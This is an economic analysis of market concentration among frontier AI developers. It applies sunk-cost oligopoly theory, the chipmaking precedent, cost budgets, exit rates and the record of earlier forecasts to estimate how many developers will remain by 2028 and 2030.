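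Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out the theory step by step. If N equal firms share total customer spending of S, each earns S/N² after production costs. Firms enter until this equals the fixed cost F, so:

N = √(S/F)

If customers spend $100 billion a year and each firm's fixed cost is $4 billion, the market can support five firms. If customer spending quadruples and the fixed cost stays the same, it can support ten. But if the firms respond by quadrupling their research budgets to $16 billion each, the market can still support only five, and the extra money pays for better products.

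Tougher price competition further lowers the number of developers the market can support. If a price war cut each firm's earnings to a quarter of S/N², only two of the original five firms could cover their costs.

Firms raise their research budgets because a better product takes customers from every rival, and a larger market makes those customers worth more. How far they go depends on how quickly the returns diminish. In Sutton's model, a product of quality u costs a firm:

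F = ε + (a/γ)(u^γ − 1)

Here ε is the basic cost of entry, a is the unit cost of research, and γ measures how steeply costs rise with quality. Customers will pay twice as much for a product of twice the quality. In a very large market the basic cost of entry stops mattering, and the number of firms settles where:

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

The size of the market has dropped out of the equation. The number of firms now depends only on how expensive it is to improve quality:

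| Number of firms | γ | Doubling quality multiplies research cost by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 84 |
| 8 | 12.3 | about 4,900 |
| 12 | 20.2 | about 1.2 million |

Twelve equal developers could survive only if research did almost nothing to attract customers. Market growth can even reduce the number of firms. With the example values in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011), the number peaks at about 3.2 (the model allows fractions of a firm) and then falls slowly towards 2.6 as the market expands. Customers still gain, because quality rises faster than price.

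The theory has fit the evidence well in industries that depend on research. Marín Uribe and Siotis (2002), in *Innovation and Market Structure*, tested it on narrowly defined chemical markets and found strong support. Sheldon argues more tentatively that it fits crop biotechnology, where many start-ups gave way to six companies that ran over 80 percent of American field trials of genetically modified crops.

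Heavy research spending does not always concentrate a market, though. In Sutton's later work, many firms can survive if research follows separate paths that serve separate groups of customers. AI looked a little like this in early 2025, when the blogger tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, listed different favourites on OpenRouter for programming, translation, finance and health. But the typical model stayed among the five most used models for only three weeks, which suggests that customers switched readily to whichever general-purpose model was best.

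### When can only a few quality leaders survive?

Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, showed that the number of firms can be limited even when fixed costs are tiny. The limit applies when all customers would choose the same product if every product were priced at the cost of making one more unit. Competition among the makers of the best products can then push prices so low that nobody wants a worse product at any price that covers its cost. The maximum number of firms depends on customers' tastes and incomes and does not rise with the size of the market.

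In their model, a customer's satisfaction equals the product's quality multiplied by the money left after buying it. Suppose a customer has a budget of 100, a basic product of quality 1 costs 5 to supply, and a better product of quality 2 costs 10. If both sell at cost, the basic product gives this customer 1 × 95 = 95 and the better one gives 2 × 90 = 180. Any customer with a budget above 15 would choose the better product. If the better product instead cost 60 to supply and sold at that price, it would give the customer with a budget of 100 only 2 × 40 = 80, so that customer would choose the basic one. A customer with a budget of 200 would still choose the better one, so both products could sell at a profit.

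Shaked and Sutton expected the limit to apply where research accounts for most of the cost of improving quality and the cost of each unit rises only slowly as quality improves. AI meets only the first condition. Better models are often larger or reason for longer, so they cost more to run, and many customers prefer cheaper ones. Customers also differ greatly in how much they will pay. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* shows that the number of firms grows with the market when these differences are wide enough.

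The total number of AI developers therefore has no fixed limit. But Shaked and Sutton's model also allows for a market in which a few leaders earn a margin while any number of firms sell an identical, inferior product at cost. Hosting companies sell open-weight models in much this way, which leaves the developers of those models with little money to pay for the next one.

### What happened in chipmaking?

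Leading-edge chipmaking is probably the closest precedent. According to tmychow, 26 manufacturers could produce 130-nanometre chips in the early 2000s, but only three could produce the more advanced 7-nanometre chips in 2020. The post gives no source for the 26, so it is best treated as approximate. Yole Group's *Capacity geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* supports the figure of three, naming TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only remaining competitors in advanced logic chips.

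A fall from 26 to three over about 18 years is a decline of 11 percent a year, at the top of the range for past price wars. The market was large and growing. Contract chipmakers alone had revenue of $181 billion in 2025, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*. But the cost of a leading plant had risen from about $31 million (in 2025 dollars) in the late 1960s to around $20 billion.

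Most of the chipmakers that gave up the leading edge stayed in business. GlobalFoundries cancelled its 7-nanometre programme in 2018 and now makes specialised chips with older technology, helped by $1.575 billion from the American government and a $3.1 billion defence contract, as Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined* reports. Its departure did little harm to customers, since AMD was already having TSMC make many of its most advanced processors, according to Communications of the ACM.

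Governments have also kept more companies trying to make advanced chips than costs alone would support. China backs SMIC, which is pushing older equipment to its limits because export controls restrict its access to newer machines, and Japan backs Rapidus, a newcomer that wants to make 2-nanometre chips. If AI follows the same course, a few developers will stay at the frontier, many more will sell older or specialised models, and governments will pay for one or two extra attempts to catch up.

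The comparison with chipmakers probably exaggerates the pressure on AI developers. A chipmaker needs its own plant and years of practice to produce chips with few defects, but an AI developer can rent computing power and learn a good deal from published research and other developers' models.

### What does a frontier model cost?

The final training run is a small part of the cost of a frontier model. An Nvidia B300 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost about $280 million at the retail rental price of $9 an hour. OpenAI and Anthropic could each complete the run in 17 hours with all the computing capacity they are expected to control by the end of 2026. DeepSeek, with less than a thirty-sixth of that capacity, would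 need at least 26 days.

Research costs far more than the training run itself, because a developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts, unreleased models and staff. No leading developer publishes a figure for research alone, but some known spending indicates the scale. Anthropic pays $15 billion a year to SpaceX alone for computing, part of which serves customers. DeepSeek spent on infrastructure at a rate of about $2.7 billion a year in the first seven months of 2026, but Huxiu reports that its founder, Liang, told investors he would like to use up their money within six months if possible. For the first round's roughly 50 billion yuan, that would be about $14 billion a year.

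A simple budget shows what this means for a large developer and a small one. The large one has revenue of $50 billion, about half the combined total of OpenAI and Anthropic. The small one has revenue of $1 billion, about what Moonshot was earning in September, plus $7.5 billion from investors, the amount Moonshot had raised in 2026 by August. In this budget, both keep half their revenue after paying the cost of serving customers, which is generous to the small developer because MiniMax kept less than a fifth.

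| Per year | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Left after serving customers | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Result with a leader's research budget ($15 billion) | $10 billion surplus | $14.5 billion shortfall |
| Result with a follower's research budget ($3 billion) | $22 billion surplus | $2.5 billion shortfall |

The small developer's $7.5 billion would last six months at the leader's rate of spending and three years at the follower's. A leader needs $30 billion in revenue to break even, and a follower needs $6 billion.

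A price war could quickly put even the large developer in financial difficulty. If it cut prices by 25 percent and its sales volume and serving costs stayed the same, its revenue would fall to $37.5 billion. After serving costs, it would have $12.5 billion left, which is less than its research budget. In practice, lower prices would attract more customers and serving costs would keep falling, but a leader's finances are less secure than you would expect from its revenue.

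Followers mostly depend on outside money. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot were together worth about $188 billion in August, roughly 90 times their combined annualised revenue. Huxiu says this multiple is well above those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and warns that slow revenue growth could make it hard to raise more money.

Companies with other businesses have a more reliable source of money. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 120 billion yuan ($17 billion) on AI infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. That would pay for more than five years of a follower's research, though most of the infrastructure presumably serves cloud customers. But both companies' free cash flow has shrunk, and Alibaba planned to raise HK$80 billion in its first share placement since listing in Hong Kong.

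### The case for concentration

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model is expensive but serving another customer is cheap, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. A developer can also adapt one model to many uses, and data, chips and skilled researchers are scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models.

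Much of the 2023 argument has held up. The developers it ranked highest, OpenAI followed by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are the three that meet the strict rule today, and competition behind them has been fierce. But two parts of the argument now look weaker. The gross margins of OpenAI and Anthropic show that serving customers isn't especially cheap, and OpenAI's early lead has not protected it, since Anthropic's best model now scores higher. The economies of scale are real but probably too weak to leave a single developer.

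A more specific estimate, by tmychow in early 2025, starts from GPT-4's training cost of about $63 million. It assumes that spending on training compute rose tenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and would rise about another thirtyfold by 2028, which gives a training run costing $19 billion.

It then estimates that the data centre would cost about 16 times as much as one training run, or $304 billion, because a data centre that lasts four years has time for 16 three-month runs. A second calculation, based on the share of an xAI data centre's cost that went on chips, gives half that, $152 billion. Even the lower figure would have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. The post concludes that, if larger models kept improving, only a few developers would survive.

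Training costs have so far risen more slowly than this. Steady growth towards $19 billion would have brought them to about $5 billion by the end of 2026. But Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations. A run of that size costs at most $280 million at retail prices.

The largest runs may be closer to the forecast. Discussing Kaplan's figures in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large model, due to start training in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That would cost about $4 billion at the same rental price. Before Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov had expected a much larger run.

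Data-centre spending, by contrast, arrived early. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested an average of at least $87 billion each in 2025, and two years at that rate would exceed the lower estimate. This spending did not force the companies to stop backing AI developers, partly because the same chips serve paying customers. The post compared costs with the big technology companies' cash and borrowing capacity but left out the revenue the models would bring in. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

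The forecast implied that training costs would grow about 3.2-fold a year. Under Sutton's basic formula, the market can support about a fifth more firms after a year in which revenue grows 4.7-fold and fixed costs grow 3.2-fold. But the new revenue went overwhelmingly to OpenAI and Anthropic, so other developers gained little from it.

### How much cheaper is it to catch up?

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with less computation, and Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut the amount needed to about a third. By that estimate, if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer with those methods could match it with 10^26, cutting the cost of the run from about $830 million to $280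 million.

This helps followers only if they learn the methods. Developers find these methods by running many experiments, and the figure for a finished model leaves out the computing those experiments use. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If the methods stay secret, algorithmic progress is another research cost and favours whoever can afford the most experiments, but if they leak within months, the leaders pay for discoveries that everyone uses.

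Leaks are common in AI. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, as tmychow notes, so researchers can take what they know to a rival. According to tmychow's post, this favours the richest developers, because without secrets the winner depends on the size of the computing budget. That seems right for competition among the leaders, but the argument leaves out followers, who need much less computing once they know what works.

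Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. This saves much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. It helps developers get close to the frontier but has not been enough to keep them there. Moonshot concluded in its technical report on Kimi K3 that quick gains from letting models reason for longer had hidden underinvestment in pretraining, the expensive first stage of training, which had widened the gap with the leaders. Moonshot then spent more on pretraining, and K3 came close to the frontier on several important tests. ByteDance's leaders have reportedly ruled out distillation and want to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with about 3 trillion for K3.

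Zhipu improved its model between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 more cheaply than by pretraining a new base model. It added reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, to the existing one. A developer can keep up this way for a while, but it will eventually need a new base model.

Open weights make catching up cheaper too, since anyone can study and adapt the best published model, as Cursor did when it built a model on top of one of Moonshot's. But open weights also reduce what followers earn, since hosting companies can sell the same models at close to cost. They therefore let more companies offer a good model but make it harder to pay for training a new one.

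### Does AI-accelerated research widen the gap?

The leading developers now use their own models to do research, which could widen their lead over other developers. The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an evaluator that had access to internal data for the assessment. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

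METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If that guess is right, spending on AI systems that do research now produces progress more reliably than before. In Sutton's model, that means a lower γ and so fewer firms. A developer with 36 times as many chips can run up to 36 times as many copies of an AI researcher, but it could never have hired that many more equally good people.

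The average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 is eight points on Epoch AI's capability index. That equals four months of progress, so the leaders gain about two points a month. If a follower starts eight points behind and gains only one point a month, it will be 20 points behind after a year, or ten months at the leaders' pace.

It is far from certain that followers are improving only half as fast. METR found an acceleration of 1.4 times across models from all developers, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic alone on the same kind of measure. The gap could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

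Leading developers may also be further ahead than their public models show. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Leaders can use such models for research months before any rival can buy access.

Anthropic evidently thinks its methods are worth protecting. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that rivals lack some of these methods and would benefit from them. We can't tell from this how long the methods will stay secret.

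Between October and December, Moonshot fell further behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, but MiniMax closed much of its own gap with a single new model. Chinese developers cannot officially buy the best American models, but their own models are good enough to speed up research and are also improving. AI-accelerated research will probably widen the leaders' advantage over the next year or two, but followers will probably still get most of the benefit within about a year. A developer delayed by that long would miss the strict list but stay on the loose one.

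### How many developers do costs allow?

In the budget above, a leader spends five times as much on research as a follower. By Sutton's formula, the market can support roughly between two and three leaders if the extra spending makes their models worth twice as much to customers, and about five if it makes them worth only a quarter more. In August, Anthropic charged about six times as much for output from Claude Opus 5 as DeepSeek charged at peak hours for V4-Pro. Part of that difference covers higher serving costs, but it still suggests that customers value quality highly, which favours the lower estimate.

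The basic formula gives similar results. If developers' combined revenue is about $130 billion and each spends $15 billion a year on research, the market can support two or three developers. If each spends only $3 billion, it can support six. These figures are for equal firms, but most revenue currently goes to two developers, so several of the six would still need outside money.

Funding for followers is plentiful for now. Nine followers that each spent $3 billion a year on research would together spend $27 billion, less than a tenth of what four American companies invested in 2025. Google, Meta, SpaceX, Alibaba and ByteDance can pay from their other businesses, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax need their investors to stay patient.

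Costs therefore allow about two to five developers under the strict rule, most likely three, and about six to twelve under the loose rule. Sales alone could support close to six leaders and followers if revenue were spread more evenly, but keeping all twelve would require investors and parent companies to keep covering losses for years.

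## Who has left the frontier so far, and did earlier predictions hold?

Since the start of 2024, four of 16 developers near the frontier have dropped out, a rate of about 10 percent a year. Inflection, 01.AI and Baichuan stopped trying to build leading models in 2024, while Mistral kept training but fell too far behind. Forecasts of rapid consolidation have so far been mostly wrong about how many developers would survive, but right that a few would collect most of the revenue.

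### Entries, exits and returns since 2023

| Date | Developer | What happened | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 01.AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot (China) | started | entry |
| 2023 | Mistral (France), xAI (US) | started | entry |
| March 2024 | Inflection (US) | Microsoft hired most of the staff and licensed the models | purchase of staff with a licence |
| June 2024 | Adept (US) | Amazon hired the founders and licensed the technology | purchase of staff with a licence |
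| August 2024 | Character.AI (US) | Google hired the founders and licensed the technology | purchase of staff with a licence |
| Mid-2024 | 01.AI (China) | stopped training its largest models | retreat to applications |
| Late 2024 | Baichuan (China) | cut spending on base models to focus on health care | retreat to applications |
| 2025 | Xiaomi (China) | released its first language models | entry |
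| February 2026 | xAI (US) | became part of SpaceX | merger |
| July 2026 | Meta, SpaceX (US) | released competitive models after falling behind | return |
| July 2026 | Thinking Machines (US) | released its first model trained from scratch | entry |
| October 2026 | Reflection (US) | released its first model | entry |
| November 2026 | Mistral (France) | had less than half of the leading score | falling behind |

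None of these companies closed outright. Inflection still exists, so a count of registered companies would miss its exit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reports that Microsoft hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, including two co-founders. Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence and about $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. What remained of Inflection turned to business customers.

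Microsoft's payment was half the $1.3 billion Inflection had raised a year earlier, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, but Reid Hoffman, another co-founder, said all of Inflection's investors would have a good outcome. Inflection had been a serious competitor. It reported using 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2, which puts that model on Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs up to mid-2025. Adept and Character.AI are not on the list, so their exits are weaker evidence about the frontier.

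01.AI left the frontier because it could not afford to keep up. Its founder, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, said very large models took too much capital. The company's 2024 revenue was only about $15 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025). Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) dates the decision to leave to mid-2024, while TechNode (2025) dates the announcement to January 2025. 01.AI now builds industry applications on DeepSeek's models. Open-weight models make it easier to leave the frontier as well as to catch up, because a company that stops training can keep its customers by using a rival's model.

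SpaceX's purchase of xAI did not change the number of developers, since SpaceX had no frontier model of its own, but it gave xAI a richer parent company. According to *The Warring States Period*, earlier versions of Grok had become uncompetitive by the time SpaceX rented its spare chips to Anthropic and Alphabet. SpaceX then bought the coding tool Cursor and used its data to train Grok 4.5. Meta's Llama models also fell behind, and the largest, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training in mid-2025. Meta hired researchers at very high salaries and recovered with its Muse Spark models.

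Moonshot recovered without a rich parent company. Monthly users of its Kimi chatbot fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025. According to Caixin, Moonshot responded by putting 80 percent of its effort into basic model research. Its K2 and K3 models made it one of the leading Chinese developers. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that Moonshot would exit because it was losing users would have been wrong.

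The American newcomers are not yet close to the leaders. Thinking Machines, run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling, a model with 41 billion active parameters trained on about 45 trillion tokens, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the company admits Inkling is not the best model available. Reflection introduced its model, Beam, and released the weights in October.

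 Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reports that it also published its methods for the later stages of training.

### How high is the exit rate?

No index covers the whole period on one scale, so the early part of any exit rate has to be reconstructed. For the loose rule, the list at the start of 2024 includes 15 developers whose models were being compared with the leading ones at the time: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Inflection, Mistral, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI. StepFun joined them during 2024. A developer leaves the list when it gives up training leading models or when its score falls below the loose threshold.

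| Year | Developers at the start | Entered | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 | 1 (StepFun) | 3 (Inflection, 01.AI, Baichuan) |
| 2025 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026, to early December | 13 | 0 | 1 (Mistral) |
| Total | 41 firm-years | 1 | 4 |

Four exits in 41 firm-years is an exit rate of 9.8 percent a year. The rate is 7.3 percent if Mistral, which still trains models, doesn't count as an exit. The number of developers fell from 15 to 12, a net decline of about 7 percent a year, which is in the middle of the range for past price wars.

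Four exits are too few for a precise estimate. Even if every developer had the same independent chance of leaving each year, four exits would be compatible with a true annual rate of about 3 to 23 percent. The estimate also depends on which developers are counted. Adding Adept and Character.AI raises it to 14 percent. Adding Baidu and Tencent instead raises it to 13 percent, assuming both qualified in 2024 and dropped out in 2026.

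The exits were also concentrated in 2024, when the exit rate was 20 percent, compared with about 4 percent over the next two years. An average of the two periods may be a poor estimate of the rate in either a funding drought or a boom.

The strict rule gives an exit rate too high to use for estimating survival. Four of the six developers known to have cleared the bar in July 2026 were below it by December. That is four exits in at most 2.5 firm-years, or at least 1.6 per firm-year. If two-thirds of developers kept falling below the bar every five months, a developer would have a 7 percent chance of staying above it for a full year. But the tests changed in October, and all four developers are still training models.

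The record is longer for the top developers. Vipra and Korinek ranked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic highest in 2023, before anyone knew which developers would last. All three have kept training models, which makes about nine firm-years without an exit since the start of 2024. Even if the annual exit rate were 28 percent, a record like this would have a 5 percent chance of occurring, so it rules out only very high rates.

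### What has kept weaker developers alive?

Stock markets have become the main source of money for some of the weaker Chinese developers. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million. It raised about HK$4.9 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had used almost 94 percent of that by the end of June, according to 全天候科技's *七月起，大模型进入“无限战争”* (2026). In July it raised another HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares equal to only 4.2 percent of the company. At the rate Zhipu used the listing money, the new money would last more than three years, though the company will probably spend faster.

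A high share price makes this kind of funding very cheap. If Zhipu's shares had been 28 percent lower, it would have had to sell about 5.7 percent of the company to raise the same amount. Its shares did fall that much the day after Moonshot released K3. If they had been 90 percent lower, it would have had to sell about 30 percent. A developer could still raise money after one such daily fall, but a lasting collapse in share prices could force several developers to retreat at about the same time.

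Larger rivals also own stakes in the smaller developers. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan have invested in Moonshot, Alibaba in MiniMax, and Tencent in DeepSeek. These investors gain if the smaller developer succeeds, even when it competes with their own models. 全天候科技 warns that the investors may reconsider if the independent developers lose their technical lead.

State investors have mattered less for staying at the frontier than their recent share of DeepSeek's funding might suggest. Most of that money arrived almost two years after 01.AI and Baichuan had retreated. Baichuan had state-backed funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen among its investors in 2024 but still cut back its base models within months, so state investors may keep a company in business without preserving its frontier research.

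In the United States, the newcomer Thinking Machines was in talks in September to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to developers, so it benefits from having more of them. Investors in new American developers also often have the right to be repaid before other shareholders if a larger company buys the business.

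Some newcomers gain customers for political reasons. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam, Reflection's open model, as an option for Western companies and governments that cannot or do not want to use Chinese models. Reflection already had deals with several American government agencies when it released Beam, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). Restrictions on Chinese models could therefore lead to more American developers while making it harder for Chinese ones to compete.

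### How well did published forecasts do?

The earliest forecast here is in Mistral AI's *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*, an investor pitch that Smith and Lewin (2023) made public in June 2023 in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published another in 2024. Lee made his forecast in a television interview, which The Edge Malaysia summarises in *AI pioneer sees handful of models surviving US, China shakeout*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast the number of large models. The most recent forecast is in DIGITIMES's *China's AI model race tightens into a three-way contest*, from February 2026.

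| Forecast | Date | Number | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, on the market | 2023 | an oligopoly, no number | none | right for revenue, too vague to score as a count |
| Mistral AI, on itself | 2023 | best technology in the field | 2027 | very unlikely |
| CNAS | 2024 | possible oligopoly at the frontier, wide spread of capabilities | none | right so far |
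| Kai-Fu Lee | March 2025 | 3 Chinese and 4 American survivors | none | 7 Chinese and 5 American on the loose list |
| Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | 51–119 models above 10^25 operations | end of 2026 | lower bound almost certainly passed |
| Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | 12–38 models above 10^26 | end of 2026 | undecided, probably near the low end |
| Epoch AI | May 2025 | about 30 models above 10^26 | start of 2027 | probably too high |
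| DIGITIMES | February 2026 | 3 Chinese competitors | none | 7 on the loose list |

Lee expected DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to survive in China, and xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States. All seven are still on the loose list, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Thirteen developers were active when Lee spoke and 12 remain, so seven picked at random would have had a 46 percent chance of all surviving. Lee left out Meta, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and StepFun, which have also survived. MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu now score higher than DeepSeek, the company he considered strongest.

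Lee gave no deadline, so the forecast could still come true. He also allowed for a fourth Chinese survivor, though he thought most markets end up with two winners, according to Futu. He had a stake in the outcome, since his company had just stopped building the largest models and had formed partnerships with Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the three Chinese developers he picked.

A year earlier, Lee had warned that a "reckoning" was coming for unprofitable AI companies (Hetzner, 2024). Soon afterward, 01.AI left the frontier, while Zhipu and MiniMax, which lost far more money, stayed because investors kept funding them.

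The idea of a three-way contest in China describes sales better than it describes the number of developers. ByteDance had 37.5 percent of the Chinese market for access to models in the first half of 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu were also among the largest sellers. Baidu is not on the loose list, which shows how different the two measures are. The idea has become a poor description of who builds good models, since MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu were within five points of one another in December.

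Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models, which is a poor substitute for the number of developers because it can keep growing while developers leave. Epoch AI's list to mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 operations from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Reaching 51 models by the end of 2026 required only one more a month from then.

The forecast for 10^26 operations is harder to score. Epoch AI's list has only two models with estimates above that level, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and it labels the second estimate speculative. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and backslashN notes that this figure includes the later stages of training. Both points make a high count less likely, so reaching 12 would depend mostly on OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Meta.

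Epoch AI's lowest scenario, about 10 such models, may turn out to be the closest, but for a different reason. Epoch AI based it on AI progress disappointing and investment leveling off. Instead, progress sped up, and better algorithms let developers build stronger models without larger training runs. Kumar and Manning's main forecast is for 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

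### Why has consolidation been slower than expected?

Forecasters mostly underestimated how much money investors would provide. Lee said in March 2025 that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models", but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all raised billions of dollars over the next 21 months. *The Warring States Period* acknowledges that its author underestimated investors' willingness to back challengers, and had expected high costs to concentrate the returns in OpenAI, Anthropic and a few large companies.

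The market also grew much faster than expected. Mistral AI's memo projected worldwide generative AI sales of 110 billion (no currency given) by 2030, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by August 2026. This persuaded investors that a successful challenger could be worth a lot.

In the memo, Mistral planned to raise 200 million in the third quarter of 2024 to train models better than GPT-4. It raised €600 million that summer, according to Fortune (2025), three times the plan. With that money, Mistral is still training models more than two years later, but its best one scores less than half as high as the leading model.

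CNAS's forecast came closest to what happened because it treated the frontier separately from everything behind it. CNAS expected rising costs to limit the number of leaders, while the cost of matching any given level of capability would fall about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. Forecasters who expected only a few "winners" usually did not say whether the losers would close, stop training or just earn less.

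A shortage of chips has not forced weaker developers out either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, which leaves a lot for others to rent or buy. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, even a follower with plenty of money could struggle to get enough chips, and the forecasts of consolidation would look right but too early.

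## What number of developers do the base rates predict?

Under the loose rule, base rates predict about 11 frontier AI developers at the end of 2028 and nine at the end of 2030, down from 12 now. Under the strict rule, the count will probably stay at three or four. These numbers are an original calculation, not a published forecast, and they are very uncertain. The 80 percent range for the loose count in 2030 is four to 14.

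### The formula

The expected number of developers after T years is:

E[N] = N₀(1 − h)^T + e(1 − (1 − h)^T)/h

Here N₀ is the number of developers now, h is the share that leave each year, and e is the number that enter each year. The first term is the number of today's developers still active after T years, and the second is the number of newcomers still active then.

Suppose there are 12 developers, 12 percent leave each year and one enters every two years. After four years, 0.88⁴ or 60 percent of the original developers remain, which is 7.2. Two newcomers have also entered, of which 1.7 remain on average, so the expected total is 8.9. If these rates held for decades, the number would settle at the entry rate divided by the exit rate (e/h), or about four, whatever the starting number.

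The exit rate h in this formula has to count only departures. The rates recorded for most older industries are net declines, which already account for entrants. Using a typical net decline of 7 percent a year as h and then adding one entrant every two years would count entrants twice, giving 10.8 developers after four years instead of the correct 9.0.

### Which rates fit AI?

Since 2024, four AI developers have exited in 41 firm-years, a rate of 9.8 percent a year. Only two of the older industries have a usable gross exit rate, which is about 4 percent for Chinese shipyards and almost 20 percent for American tyre makers. The midpoint of these two rates is 12 percent.

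The forecast gives the two sources equal weight by counting the older industries as another 41 firm-years with 4.9 exits, for a total of 8.9 exits in 82 firm-years, or 11 percent a year. AI's record comes from the right industry, but it is short and covers a period when investors were generous. The older industries' record includes hard times as well as good ones, but most of the firms that left were tiny. The choice of weights matters little, since using only AI's record would raise the 2030 forecast by about half a developer and using only the older industries would lower it by about the same amount.

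The American and Chinese records are too similar to justify separate base rates. One American developer left in 16 firm-years, and two Chinese developers left in 22. If one more American developer had left, the American rate would be the higher of the two.

Entry is harder to estimate. StepFun is the only developer that clearly joined the loose list after the start of 2024, a rate of about one every three years. Reflection may be another. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts for six new start-ups, gives Reflection's Beam model a score of 30 on the Artificial Analysis index. That is 46 percent of the current leading score, but it would have been 52 percent in late October. Counting Reflection doubles the entry rate to about two every three years. The forecast uses an intermediate rate of 0.5 a year and keeps the starting number at 12.

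Three big Chinese companies from other industries have also begun developing their own language models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Meituan says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips (Fortune, 2026). But heavy use on OpenRouter often reflects a low price, so it does not show that Meituan clears the loose bar.

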